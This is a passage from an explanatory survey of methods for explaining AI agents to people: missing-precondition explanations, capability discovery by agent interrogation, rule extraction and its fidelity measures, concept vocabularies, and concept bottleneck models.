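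The Sokoban concepts came from graduate students who didn't know the research. They tried the game in a browser and described what they thought mattered for particular actions. Six of them produced 25 distinct concepts for the variant with a switch, and seven produced 38 for another variant, in which pushing the box from pink cells costs more. The researchers kept the 18 and 32 concepts that occurred often enough in the game, and trained image classifiers that were right 99.46 and 99.34 per cent of the time.

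In every case the program found the expected explanation, but its confidence varied a lot. It averaged over 0.99 for the Sokoban cost explanations and 0.86 for the foil on Montezuma's fourth screen. For one foil on the first screen it was only 0.511, because the missing precondition was so common. (The paper's appendix gives an average of 0.504 for all three first-screen foils, which is hard to square with 0.511 being the lowest value, but either figure is close to a coin toss.)

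After about 100 samples, the program had eliminated every other candidate, but its confidence in the correct explanation was still low because the formula allows for the real reason being a concept nobody has supplied. If the vocabulary were certain to contain a missing precondition, the remaining candidate would have to be it. This caution is sensible in general, since the system is meant to withhold explanations below a confidence threshold. But going by the appendix, a threshold of 0.9 would have suppressed all four Montezuma explanations, which were all correct. The researchers had also written the Montezuma concepts with these failures in mind, so the test provides little evidence about how the method works when the vocabulary leaves something out.

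Six hundred examples per concept is a lot to ask of a user, but vision-language models, which answer questions about images, may save some of this work. The system can turn a concept into a yes-or-no question about the screen. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) compared giving such answers to a symbolic planner with letting the model choose actions directly. In a block-stacking task, the planner solved 46 per cent of the problems and the model alone solved 9 per cent. In a simulated household, the planner solved 5 per cent and the model alone solved 34 per cent, because the camera showed only part of the scene and wrong answers accumulated.

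*SkillWrapper* (2025) reports accuracies of 86.7 and 98.5 per cent for answers of this kind on two robots. At 86.7 per cent, strict elimination would be too unreliable to use, since a true precondition would have roughly a one in four chance of surviving ten successes. On the robot with the lower accuracy, two related concepts, "gripper empty" and "holding", caused all the planning failures, and their errors occurred at almost the same time. Average accuracy can therefore look tolerable even when the few concepts that matter most are unreliable, and a confidence formula that treats errors as independent will not account for this.

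### Do the explanations help people?

In a first study, students saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. For failed foils, one explanation named the missing precondition, and the other showed the failing state and said only that the action couldn't be carried out there. Nineteen of 20 participants chose the one with the precondition. For costly foils, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation that linked costs to concepts over a list of each action's cost. The appendix gives this second result as 14 of 20, which would not be a statistically significant preference.

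Participants rated the completeness of the explanation they had chosen at 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. The few who said what was missing mostly wanted to know more about the rules, such as which actions would have been possible. The alternative to the precondition explanation was weak in this study, since "the action can't be carried out there" barely explains anything.

The Sokoban comparison with saliency maps measured players' performance rather than their preferences. Players had three minutes to finish the game and could earn a bonus for speed. Those who read the missing precondition were about three times as fast as those who saw a saliency map, and they needed an average of 36 steps compared with 53. Both differences were statistically significant, although the average time in the saliency group was uncertain by about a minute either way.

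Sreedharan and colleagues collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who didn't report looking at the explanation. If players were more likely to ignore one kind of explanation than the other, discarding these responses could have skewed the comparison. Before playing, both groups studied five of the game's concepts and took a quiz on them, which probably prepared them better for an explanation written in concepts than for the other kind. Everyone in both studies was a student (all graduate students according to the text, but some undergraduates according to the appendix), so the results may not carry over to people with less practice at working out rules.

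The researchers made the saliency maps by training a reinforcement learner on the game and recording which parts of the image affected its network. A saliency map is therefore meant to show something about the computation, whereas the written precondition stated a rule of the game. The experiment is good evidence that preconditions teach the task, but it provides little evidence about which explanation better describes the agent.

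Saliency maps can be unreliable even for their intended use. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, recount how Atrey, Clary and Jensen altered scenes in Atari games, for instance by mirroring the wall in Breakout, and found that popular explanations based on saliency maps often didn't hold up. Maier and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ground truth. Nobody knows how the network really decides, so a map can be plausible but wrong. A precondition is much easier to check, because a tester can put the hero beside the skull, press left and see what happens.

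Pictures can help explain a decision when they show what should have been different. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the agent's experience in reverse to generate images of a world in which the expected action would have made sense. Seventy participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Those who saw the generated images identified the cause in 64.9 per cent of cases, compared with 26.5 per cent for those who saw only the video and snapshots from it. The images did not help them identify it faster.

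These explanations still depended on a vocabulary. Participants answered by choosing an object and a verb phrase from two short lists, so the questionnaire supplied the concepts and the pictures helped people choose among them. The setting was also easy for such images, because the researchers had deliberately trained the agents so that any change to the kitchen would disrupt their behaviour.

### The policy is not an input

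To find a missing precondition, the program needs the failing state, the failing action, the concepts, a way to sample states and a model to try actions in. To explain a costly foil, it also needs the cost of the agent's plan. It does not use the rule by which the agent chose its plan. It would give the same explanation for another agent with the same model and a plan of the same cost, even if that agent had found its plan by luck. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers produced the plan by playing the game themselves, so there was no agent whose reasoning the explanation could have matched.

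In the terms used so far, the explanation is accurate about the agent's model, provided the sampling and the classifiers are good enough.

Sreedharan and colleagues connect the explanation to the agent by assuming that the agent decides soundly from its model, though they acknowledge that it may not. If it does, a user can rely on the agent not to act against the stated rule. This helps the user predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't identify what caused the decision, because an agent that reasons perfectly may have chosen to jump without ever considering walking through the skull.

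Soundness is a strong assumption for a learned policy. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) tests the policy directly. The user describes the state as a set of factors, and a program searches for the smallest change to them that makes the policy choose a different action. The paper compares a policy before and after training in a game where a taxi collects a passenger, using a state with both in the same place. The trained policy picked the passenger up. It still did so when the destination was changed, but not when either the taxi or the passenger was moved one step. The untrained policy drove north into a wall, and small changes to the state led to arbitrary other moves.

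For both policies, a precondition search would find that picking up the passenger requires the taxi to be where the passenger is, because this is a rule of the game and training doesn't change it. Elashkin and Grumberg's method can distinguish a policy that follows the rule from one that doesn't.

The search works only on discrete states and takes a lot of computation when many of them lead to the same action. It also depends on the user's choice of factors. If the delivery robot reaches for the key because of a yellow lamp, the program can detect this only if the user has listed the lamp as a factor. The method shows which changes to the input alter the action, but not what happens inside the network.

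Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also start from features that experts choose, in their case the number of units of each type in a strategy game. They estimate from recorded games which features influence which others. They present the resulting graph as faithful to the agent's behaviour but do not claim that it recovers the agent's internal reasoning. Their estimates assume that the features include everything relevant. When a relevant feature is missing, Sreedharan and colleagues' search can at least signal this by running out of candidates. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, measure how well symbolic rules match an agent's behaviour, but for its whole policy rather than for one decision.

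The two approaches work well together. A precondition search can establish that walking left would have been fatal, and changing the scene can then show whether the skull affected the agent's decision. For example, an experimenter could edit the console's memory to remove the skull and run the agent again from the same spot. If the hero still jumps, the precondition is true of the game, but the skull did not cause the jump.

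## How can symbols describe what an agent can do overall?

Citing a missing precondition answers one question about one choice. Someone who has just bought a household robot may not know enough about it to ask good questions, and needs something broader, such as a list of the jobs it can do and the conditions under which it can do each one.

A description of a whole agent can list its capabilities, meaning what it can bring about, or its policy rules, meaning what it tends to do. The delivery robot can reach the office by the side entrance if someone sends it that way, but it never chooses that route itself. The route is therefore one of its capabilities, but an accurate set of policy rules would leave it out. A guard would need the capabilities to check whether the robot could enter a restricted room, while a cleaner deciding which corridor to keep clear would need the policy rules.

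### From keystrokes to capabilities

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) uses a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and escape through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes, and we can learn little from them about what it can achieve, because good and bad players press the same keys.

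The user supplies a vocabulary of facts, such as "the monster is alive" and "the player has the key", with a test for each. The program then finds the capabilities itself:

1. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records the states the agent passes through.
2. It translates every state into the user's facts. Many states now look the same, because the vocabulary leaves out details such as which way Link is facing, so the program drops the repetitions.
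3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability. Facts that became true or false are its effects.
4. It replaces particular objects with placeholders, so that defeating Ganon in cell 5 becomes defeating a monster in some cell, and merges candidates that now match.

A reader would call one of the resulting capabilities "defeat the monster". To use it, the player must be next to a living monster. Afterwards the monster is dead, its cell is empty and the player is no longer next to it.

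### Settling the preconditions by experiment

Recordings alone leave an action's preconditions uncertain. If Link never had the key when he defeated the monster, not having the key could be a requirement for defeating it or a coincidence. The program resolves this by agent interrogation, which *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) defines as working out an agent's unknown model from its answers to a given class of queries.

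*Asking the Right Questions* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives the example of an agent trying to load a package into a truck twice in a row. If loading requires the package to be at the depot, the second attempt should fail, because the package is already in the truck. If loading has no such precondition, both attempts should succeed. Only the agent's first attempt succeeds, which rules out the description without the precondition.

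In the Zelda game, a capability might require a given fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The program takes two descriptions that differ on this and searches for a situation where they predict different results. The agent can't follow instructions that name a capability, so the program gives it a series of states to pass through and records how far it gets.

Suppose one description of "defeat the monster" requires the monster to be alive and another requires it to be dead. The program puts Link beside a living monster and sets the same scene without the monster as the target. The agent reaches the target, which would be impossible under the second description, so the program discards that description. The result also fits a description in which the monster can be alive or dead, so it doesn't show that the monster must be alive. The program has to compare that description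 with the first one separately.

Verma and colleagues prove that the finished description fits all the recordings and lists only things the agent can do. The proof assumes that the game is deterministic and fully visible, that the vocabulary can express the capabilities, and that the agent can get between any two states that look the same in that vocabulary. The vocabulary can omit the direction Link faces, because he can turn round. But if it omitted a delivery robot's battery charge, a robot with a flat battery would look the same as a charged one, and the list would include deliveries the robot couldn't make.

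### Tests on games and people

The researchers tested the method on four small video games, with agents that either followed fixed, hand-written policies or searched for a solution each time. None of the agents was a trained network. Larger game grids required more queries. The agents with fixed policies needed more queries than the searching agents in almost every case, because they often failed to pass through the requested states. When this happens, it is hard to tell whether the agent can't reach a state or its policy just doesn't take it there, since another sequence of keystrokes might have worked.

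For the user study, the researchers recruited 108 people online and analysed the answers of 84. One group of 41 read what each key does, and the other 43 read descriptions of six discovered capabilities. Both groups then saw five pairs of game scenes and chose the sequence that would lead from the first scene to the second. The capability group answered more questions correctly and was faster on all five, by a statistically significant margin each time. This group also matched the descriptions to short summaries. Everyone recognised "defeat the monster", but 16 per cent mistook "pick up the key" for "break the key".

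Part of this advantage comes from having less to keep track of. In the sample question shown in the paper, the other group compared sequences of about a dozen key presses, while a single capability such as "go next to the key" covers several presses. The questions were also about how Link could reach a scene, not what this particular agent would do, so the study provides little evidence about predicting an agent's habits.

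### Capabilities with uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends interrogation to agents whose actions don't always work. In its example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged and it is at the item's location. When it tries, it ends up holding the item 70 per cent of the time, loses its charge 20 per cent of the time, and nothing changes the other 10 per cent.

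A query is now a small policy, such as "if your arm is empty, pick up an item from the table, and if you are holding one, take it to the dishwasher". In the experiments, the agent carried out each query five times. The program first works out which outcomes are possible and then counts how often each occurs. Five runs alone are too few, since an outcome with a probability of 0.1 has a 59 per cent chance of never appearing. But the program pools the runs from all its queries. Unlike the Zelda method, this one must be given the names of the capabilities in advance.

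The researchers tested their method on five simulated agents. It learned from one problem with at most seven objects and was then tested on problems with more. On four of the agents, they compared it with GLIB, a method that explores by setting distant goals. Their method needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that one version of GLIB needed to reach its best accuracy. However, the agents were all planning systems, and the café robot's own planner supplied the facts in its vocabulary, so a vocabulary from a user might fit less well.

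In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) present a method intended for systems such as foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. The method uses a tree search to choose test tasks that narrow down the possible symbolic models of what a system can do.

### Rules that imitate a policy

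Researchers usually describe what an agent tends to do by fitting a readable substitute model to its recorded choices. In 2017, Hayes and Shah built an early system of this kind that observed a robot controller in operation and answered questions such as "when do you do this?" with a short logical combination of facts. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 34 papers that fit a substitute model to a trained policy, of which 17 use decision trees and only two use sets of if-then rules. Other researchers summarise a policy by showing clips of important moments, which requires no vocabulary but leaves viewers to work out the rule.

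Veronese and colleagues use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. Each example consists of the facts true at one moment, the action the agent took, and the actions it could have taken instead. The program looks for the shortest set of rules that gives the chosen action and none of the others.

In the main test, two trained robots share a simulated warehouse with 32 shelves and earn a reward only for delivering a requested shelf. Under one learned rule, a robot carrying nothing goes forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under another, a robot carrying a requested shelf turns right if the delivery point is to the east.

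Veronese and colleagues define four measures for such rules:

- The activation rate of an action is the share of the times the agent took it when the rules also gave it.
- Feature coverage is the share of all the conditions in the rules that use a given feature.
- Syntactic distance compares how two rule sets are written. For each action, it is 1 minus the number of rules the sets share, divided by the number of different rules in the two together.
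- Semantic distance does the same calculation with the actions that the two sets give in the same state.

During training, the overall activation rate in the warehouse rose from about 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent. (The paper describes the overall rate as a sum over actions, which could exceed 100 per cent, so the trend is more informative than the figure.) The rate for loading a shelf rose a lot, while the rates for movements hardly changed. The researchers suggest this is because loading has one clear use, whereas a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. The vocabulary may also be part of the reason, because it has no fact for which way the robot is facing. Unless "north" means straight ahead, no rule can reliably identify when going forward helps.

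As training went on, the two robots' rules gave increasingly similar actions, except for right turns, but the rules themselves stayed about as different as before. The distances also kept changing after the reward, the usual measure of training progress, had levelled off, which suggests that the policies were still changing.

To see which kinds of fact mattered most, the researchers scrambled the values of one kind at a time, for example by changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf". The activation rate fell most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were. The recorded actions stayed the same throughout, so the test shows which facts the rules depend on, but not which facts the network depends on.

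### Measuring fidelity

The activation rate doesn't count the times a rule gives an action that the agent didn't take, although the search for rules discourages such errors. A more common measure is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the share of states in which the substitute and the original policy choose the same action.

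Suppose a robot makes 100 choices, of which 10 are to load and 90 are to move. Here are three possible rules for loading, each of which predicts a move in all other states:

| When the rule says to load | Correct loads | False loads | Activation rate for loading | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the robot is carrying nothing | 10 | 40 | 100% | 60% |
| When it is carrying nothing and is at a requested shelf | 9 | 3 | 90% | 96% |
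| Never | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The first rule has a perfect activation rate but is wrong in most of the states where it gives loading as the action. The third has 90 per cent fidelity even though it omits the one action that makes the robot useful. Anyone assessing a description therefore needs to know its errors for each action, especially if the rare actions are dangerous.

A substitute's performance on the task does not show how well it describes the agent. In the SILVER experiments, a decision tree fitted to a trained Ms. Pac-Man agent scored higher than the agent, so the tree must have chosen differently in some states that affected the score. The accompanying study asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action the tree would choose, so it tested whether they could read the tree rather than whether they could predict the agent.

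### Short rules or faithful ones

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) handles agents whose actions are quantities, such as how hard to accelerate. It divides the possible states into regions and fits a simple formula for the action in each. It measures fidelity, performance and size separately. Fidelity is the average error in the action, and size is the number of parameters in the rules.

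An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs many small steps to follow a slanted boundary. ORCAID can follow that boundary with a single condition on a weighted sum, such as "position plus twice the speed is below 1". The reported results on nine control tasks show better fidelity with smaller models than earlier methods achieved. But a low parameter count doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model, because a weighted sum of position and speed may have no everyday name, unlike a concept such as "the car is slow".

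If the vocabulary and form of the rules are fixed, describing a trained policy more faithfully usually takes more rules or more conditions, because the policy has exceptions that a short rule leaves out. How much detail to include depends on the consequences of those exceptions. Omitting a robot's odd detour in an empty corridor makes the rules easier to read, but it would be dangerous to omit the one situation in which the robot doesn't stop for people.

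### States unlike the recorded ones

A fidelity score applies only to the sampled states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues sample the states a policy visits and small random variations on them, because covering all possible states becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Their regions still cover every state, so the substitute gives an action even where there were no samples nearby. A set of logical rules may have no rule that matches an unfamiliar state, in which case the reader can at least see the gap.

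Veronese and colleagues tested the rules from the small warehouse on behaviour recorded in harder versions. The rules' activation rates generally fell, particularly in warehouses with 80 shelves, but the rate for loading stayed high. Capability descriptions may also fail in new settings because they use placeholders. If a later level had an armoured monster and the vocabulary had only the word "monster" for it, the description would wrongly imply that Link could defeat it.

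The agent itself may also change, for instance through further training. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) update an old description of the agent using a few new observations and selected queries. The work required is proportional to how much the agent has changed, so updating takes much less work than starting again.

New recordings reveal a mistaken rule only if they separate things that occurred together in the earlier recordings. For the robot that reaches towards yellow lamps, the rule "take the key when at the dock" would match every choice recorded in the first building but fail in a building without the lamp.

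## Where do the concepts come from, and what if one is missing?

A program that describes the robot drawn to yellow lamps can't refer to the lamp unless "lamp" is in its vocabulary. People can supply the concepts in that vocabulary, an algorithm can invent the ones a planner needs, or a language model can propose them.

### Asking people

Sreedharan and colleagues had to do a lot of work to turn the Sokoban concepts they collected from students into usable symbols. The students saw three example concepts from Pac-Man before they wrote their own. The researchers then grouped descriptions that meant the same thing, skipped entries that described a strategy instead of a state, and dropped four they couldn't make sense of. For each remaining concept, they wrote a script to find states where it was true, which typically gave the classifier around 200 positive examples.

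The students supplied the words, but the researchers' scripts determined which states each word covered. The classifiers' accuracy of over 99 per cent therefore measures agreement with the researchers' reading of what a student wrote. This hardly matters for "switch on", but it could matter a lot for something like "box close to the wall".

Kambhampati and colleagues want the grounding to approximate how the end user understands the word. They think labels from crowd workers are good enough for everyday concepts, which people mostly agree on, but that specialised fields need their own data. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest reducing the cost with a shared database of common concepts for each kind of task.

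### Inventing symbols that make planning work

An algorithm can derive symbols from what a planner needs to know. In 2018, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez did this using a robot's skills. For each skill, one symbol stands for the states where it can start and another for the states where it can end. A sequence of skills will work if every state where one skill can end is a state where the next can start, so these symbols are enough to check a plan. In the same year, Asai and Fukunaga trained a network to compress pictures of puzzles into strings of on-off values and to redraw the pictures from them. A planner then searched over the strings. A person can view the resulting plan as a series of pictures, but the on-off values have no names.

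Bonet and Geffner needed only a graph of the task, with unlabelled states as its nodes and named actions as the arrows between them. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, use a similar method to teach robots from as few as five demonstrations of a skill:

1. A person demonstrates a skill, such as moving a block, and labels it. The robot keeps one picture from before and one from after.
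2. The person compares the pictures with earlier ones and says which show the same situation.
3. The program draws a graph with a node for each situation and an arrow for each skill, then merges nodes that are interchangeable.
4. A solver searches for the simplest planning model that produces a graph of exactly the same shape.

If the robot can only open and close a door, the graph has two nodes, and a single fact, p, is enough to tell them apart. The graph determines how facts such as p change, but not whether p means "the door is open" or "the door is shut", because swapping true and false gives an equally simple model with the same graph.

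The person supplies meaning by labelling the skills and matching pictures. Lorang and colleagues assume that the graph is complete and free of errors, so their method depends heavily on the matching. If the door has a bolt that the pictures don't show, the person will match a bolted door with an unbolted one, and the solver will have no basis for creating a symbol for the bolt.

The robot does use the invented facts, though. For each skill, the program works out which objects' facts change and hides all the other objects from the network that moves the arm. So an explanation in these facts would be hard to read, but it could accurately describe part of the computation, which an explanation in the Sokoban concepts can't do.

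### Letting a language model write the vocabulary

Symbols from a language model come with names. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, built a vocabulary from 12,393 videos of robots handling objects:

1. The program picks still frames from each video at moments when a measure of overall brightness peaks or bottoms out.
2. A vision-language model compares successive frames, names the action between them, and lists its preconditions and effects, adding new facts where it needs them.
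3. A language model revises the result and writes five test problems. It sees only the list of facts at this point, so it can't tailor the problems to faulty actions. A planner has to solve at least three.
4. Another language model reads the plan for the hardest problem solved and looks for physical nonsense, such as stacking an object on itself.

If a description still fails after five rounds of corrections, the program discards it. The remaining descriptions produced 2,875 facts and 3,137 actions. On 100 new tasks, the system's success rate was up to 58 per cent higher than that of the strongest competing methods.

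Separate videos often produced different names for the same fact, so the program finds similar names and uses a language model to check whether they are equivalent. It also merges equivalent actions, and the merged action keeps the preconditions of both. If one video showed a locked door and another an unlocked one, the merged action might require a key for every door.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, start from short written descriptions of the actions, which leave out preconditions and effects. They report that a single fact can end up with two names, such as "tile-clear" and "tile-free". Their program checks each action for such errors, then accepts the whole model once at least one planner solves a sample problem with it.

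Checking whether a planner can solve a problem reveals missing effects more reliably than missing preconditions. A missing effect may leave the planner unable to reach the goal, whereas a missing precondition makes planning easier. For example, if open-door lacks the precondition has-key, the delivery robot's planner returns a plan that skips the key. When a plan fails, though, people need to know about missing preconditions. The language model that reads plans in UniDomain may catch some of these errors, if common sense is enough to spot them.

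These vocabularies are readable because the models learned their words from text that people wrote. But a system can still ground a familiar word wrongly. A reader will assume that "tile-clear" means a tile is clear, even if the system applies it to the wrong tiles. Ye and colleagues designed their process to run without human input, so no person corrects such errors during it.

### Two states that look the same

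Any of these vocabularies may lack a concept. The elimination search described earlier reports this when it runs out of candidates, but it can also run out because the real rule is an either-or combination that nobody put on the list. Comparing whole states avoids this problem. Suppose the delivery robot's vocabulary for opening a door has two facts:

| State | At the door | Has the key | Opening the door |
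|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | true | true | succeeds |
| Monday evening | true | true | fails |

Any rule written in these two facts, however complicated, must give the same answer for both states, so it can't explain the failure. The action fails because a guard has bolted the door from the inside, which the vocabulary can't express. In the earlier notation, C(s) is the same for both states but T(s, a) is a failure in only one, so no symbolic model in this vocabulary can be accurate for a set of states that includes both. Adding the concept "bolted" to the vocabulary distinguishes the two states.

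A faulty detector can produce the same sign as a missing concept. Suppose there is no bolt, and the detector for "has the key" is right 98 per cent of the time. The robot tries the door in 1,000 states, half of them with the key. The detector reports a key in 490 of the 500 states that have one and in 10 of the 500 that don't. The door stays shut in those last 10, so 10 of the 500 attempts with an apparent key, or 2 per cent, fail even though the vocabulary is complete. If 20 per cent failed, detector errors alone would not explain it.

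Chance can also look like a missing concept. Suppose the lock is worn and jams one time in ten. In a simulator, an engineer can restore the failing state and try again. If the door is bolted, every attempt will fail, while the probability of five failures in a row from jamming alone is 1 in 100,000. Repetition doesn't expose a detector error, because the detector will misread the same picture in the same way each time, and a robot without the key will keep failing. Someone has to check the picture to see whether the robot has the key.

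A concept can also be missing without any such conflict. If the vocabulary includes "after six o'clock" and the guard always bolts the door at six, no two states will have the same description and different outcomes. The program will infer that the door can't be opened after six. Bolting the door at noon would expose the error, but someone has to think of trying it. Large vocabularies make such errors harder to notice, since two states rarely match on hundreds of facts. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system interpreting a person's demonstration may make a similar mistake by explaining it with the concepts it already has. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about its inferences.

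### Learning a new concept

Sometimes a person reveals a missing concept by using a word the system doesn't know. *SECURE* (2024) studies robots that receive an instruction containing at least one unfamiliar concept and have to learn it in conversation. In *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (2023), learning can begin when a teacher says "This is a brandy glass" and the program adds a symbol with one positive example and no negative ones. *SECURE* points out that the robot can't assume that concepts exclude each other. For example, a brandy glass is also a glass.

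One example doesn't show where the concept ends, and asking about random states is a slow way to find more if the concept is rarely true. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, reduce the number of questions by using what the person knows about cause and effect. In their test, an agent in a small grid version of Minecraft has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from planks, or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the vocabulary has only "has the broken ladder". Their system, PRESCA, learns "in the storage area" as follows:

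1. The user tells the system that the agent must be in the storage area just before it gets the broken ladder.
2. The agent acts at random until "has the broken ladder" becomes true. The state just before that is a positive example.
3. The agent takes short random walks from such states, and the user labels the states it passes through. Most are still in the storage area.
4. The user labels randomly chosen states, which mostly provide negative examples.
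5. The system trains a classifier on the labels. It then trains the agent with a penalty for every state that the classifier places in the storage area.

The system needed 303 labels, only three more than the 100 positive and 200 negative examples the researchers had asked for. They also tried starting from known concepts further along the causal chain, such as "has a ladder", so the system had to learn the concepts in between. For these, the user also drew boxes around the relevant part of some pictures. A chain of two links took 381 labels and 15 boxes, or 527 labels without boxes. A chain of three took 382 labels and 30 boxes, or 689 labels without boxes.

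In every version, the agent delivered the ladder and kept out of the storage area on all ten maps. An agent trained without the preference always went in, but the researchers had ensured this by giving it an extra reward for fetching the broken ladder. The user was also a program that answered every question correctly. A real person might make mistakes, give up well before the three-hundredth question, or not know the causal link. The experiment shows that the questions were well chosen, but the results include no version that asked only about random states, so they don't show how many questions the method saved.

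PRESCA also relies on the user to name the missing concept. When a failed explanation is the only sign of a gap, the system has to ask the user for concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues expect that an open request would produce irrelevant ones. They suggest highlighting the parts of the scene that seem important to the agent, asking for concepts about those parts, and then testing each suggestion. Two states with the same description but different outcomes would also make a good prompt. For example, a person shown pictures of the door on Monday morning and Monday evening only has to say what is different, provided the pictures show the bolt.

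### When two people mean different things by one word

PRESCA keeps the new concept for later users, so they don't have to do the labelling themselves, but this assumes that they would apply the word to the same states. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites research showing that people differ markedly in how they understand a concept and in what they think it includes. According to *Alignment Games* (2026), people's training is one cause. For example, taxonomists share a highly structured set of categories, while park workers have more pragmatic ones.

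Such differences can make a vocabulary adequate for one person and inadequate for another. Suppose two players of Montezuma's Revenge both use the concept "near the skull", and moving left fails only when the skull is one step away:

| Distance to the skull | First player | Second player | Moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | near | near | fails |
| 2 steps | not near | near | succeeds |
| 3 steps | not near | near | succeeds |
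| 4 steps | not near | not near | succeeds |

The explanation "you can't move left when you are near the skull" is exactly right for the first player. For the second, the states one and two steps from the skull have the same description but different outcomes, so the vocabulary lacks a concept to distinguish them. A classifier trained on both players' labels would get conflicting labels at two and three steps.

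One response is to learn each person's meaning separately. *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions*, by Hristov, Penkov and colleagues, combines a person's instructions with a view of the scene and a record of where the person was looking, so that a robot can learn that person's use of a word from little data. *SYNAPSE* (2024) learns concepts that depend on personal preference, using a few demonstrations and an explanation in words from the person. It builds each new concept as a short program out of simpler concepts, and learns any of those that its library lacks.

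Another response is to sort people into types. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) does this for people with different beliefs about a task. In its simulated rescue, one type of supervisor thinks refuelling is unnecessary and that puddles can break the robot. Another objects when the robot picks up a first-aid kit. The system asks people whether each step would make sense to them if they knew certain facts. For each person, it then finds the smallest set of facts that would make every step make sense, and it groups people whose sets are similar.

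To choose the number of groups, the system counts disagreements, cases where two people in the same group would have the same information but judge the same step differently. As groups are added, this count should fall steeply until each type has its own group, and only slowly after that. The system works out a new user's type from their reactions and adjusts its explanations as it goes.

Soni and colleagues do not apply this to the meanings of words, but the same count could be used there. The two Montezuma players would disagree about two of the four states if they were grouped together, and putting them in separate groups would remove that disagreement. The system could then keep a separate "near the skull" classifier for each player. With only a handful of labels from each person, though, it would be hard to tell a different meaning from a careless answer.

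### Familiar words or sufficient ones

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that invented symbols will match human ones, and cite the symbols of Konidaris and colleagues and of Bonet and Geffner as examples. It is just as fair to object that a human vocabulary may lack a concept the explanation needs. "At the door" and "has the key" are easy to understand, but they can't explain why the door stayed shut.

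Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, define what a vocabulary needs for planning. Roughly, the robot must be able to carry out in the world any solution that works in the symbols. The two-fact door model fails this test because a plan to open the door works in the model but fails in the world when the bolt is on. Chen and colleagues take the symbols and the function that assigns them to states as given. The requirement is the same whether a person wrote them or a program learned them, and nobody has to be able to understand the symbols.

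The two kinds of vocabulary could complement each other. If a program has invented a fact that is true on Monday morning and false on Monday evening, it could show a person a dozen states of each kind and ask what distinguishes them. If the person answers "bolted", that word joins the vocabulary along with its first examples. They might instead answer "dark outside", so they should also label some new states where only one of the two descriptions is true. If they can't find a name, the system would have to teach them the concept or mark its explanation as incomplete. Kambhampati and colleagues use the term vocabulary reconciliation for this process of adding words, teaching them and correcting differences in their grounding.

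Even a vocabulary that people understand and that suffices for planning could leave out the yellow lamp. The lamp doesn't affect whether the key opens the door, so comparing successes and failures would never reveal that the concept is missing. An engineer would have to look for two states with the same description in which the robot chooses different actions.

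## Does making an agent decide through named concepts solve the problem?

A concept bottleneck model restricts a network to deciding from a list of named concepts. A policy restricted in this way cannot tell apart two states with the same description, so it treats them alike, and a yellow lamp missing from the list cannot affect what the robot does. Nobody then needs to look for states that share a description but are treated differently.

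### From input to concepts to decision

The network has two parts. A concept predictor turns the input, such as a camera image, into a score for each concept, and a decision layer turns the scores into an output. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to image recognition work from 2009 and credits Koh and others with the first systematic study, in 2020.

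Suppose the delivery robot is at the door and its predictor gives "has the key" a score of 0.9, so the decision layer chooses to open the door. A person notices that the gripper is holding a luggage tag and sets the score to 0. The decision layer runs again on the corrected scores and sends the robot back to the rack. If the robot had tried the door anyway, the person would know that the decision layer was at fault as well.

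There are three main ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the predictor learns from images with concept labels, and the decision layer learns from the true concept values. The decision layer never meets the predictor's mistakes during training, so it may cope badly with them later.
- In sequential training, the predictor learns first, and the decision layer then learns from the predictor's scores, mistakes included.
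- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising decision error + λ × concept error. A large λ keeps the scores close to the labels. A small λ lets them drift towards whatever improves the decision.

For an agent, the reward takes the place of the decision error.

### Agents with a bottleneck

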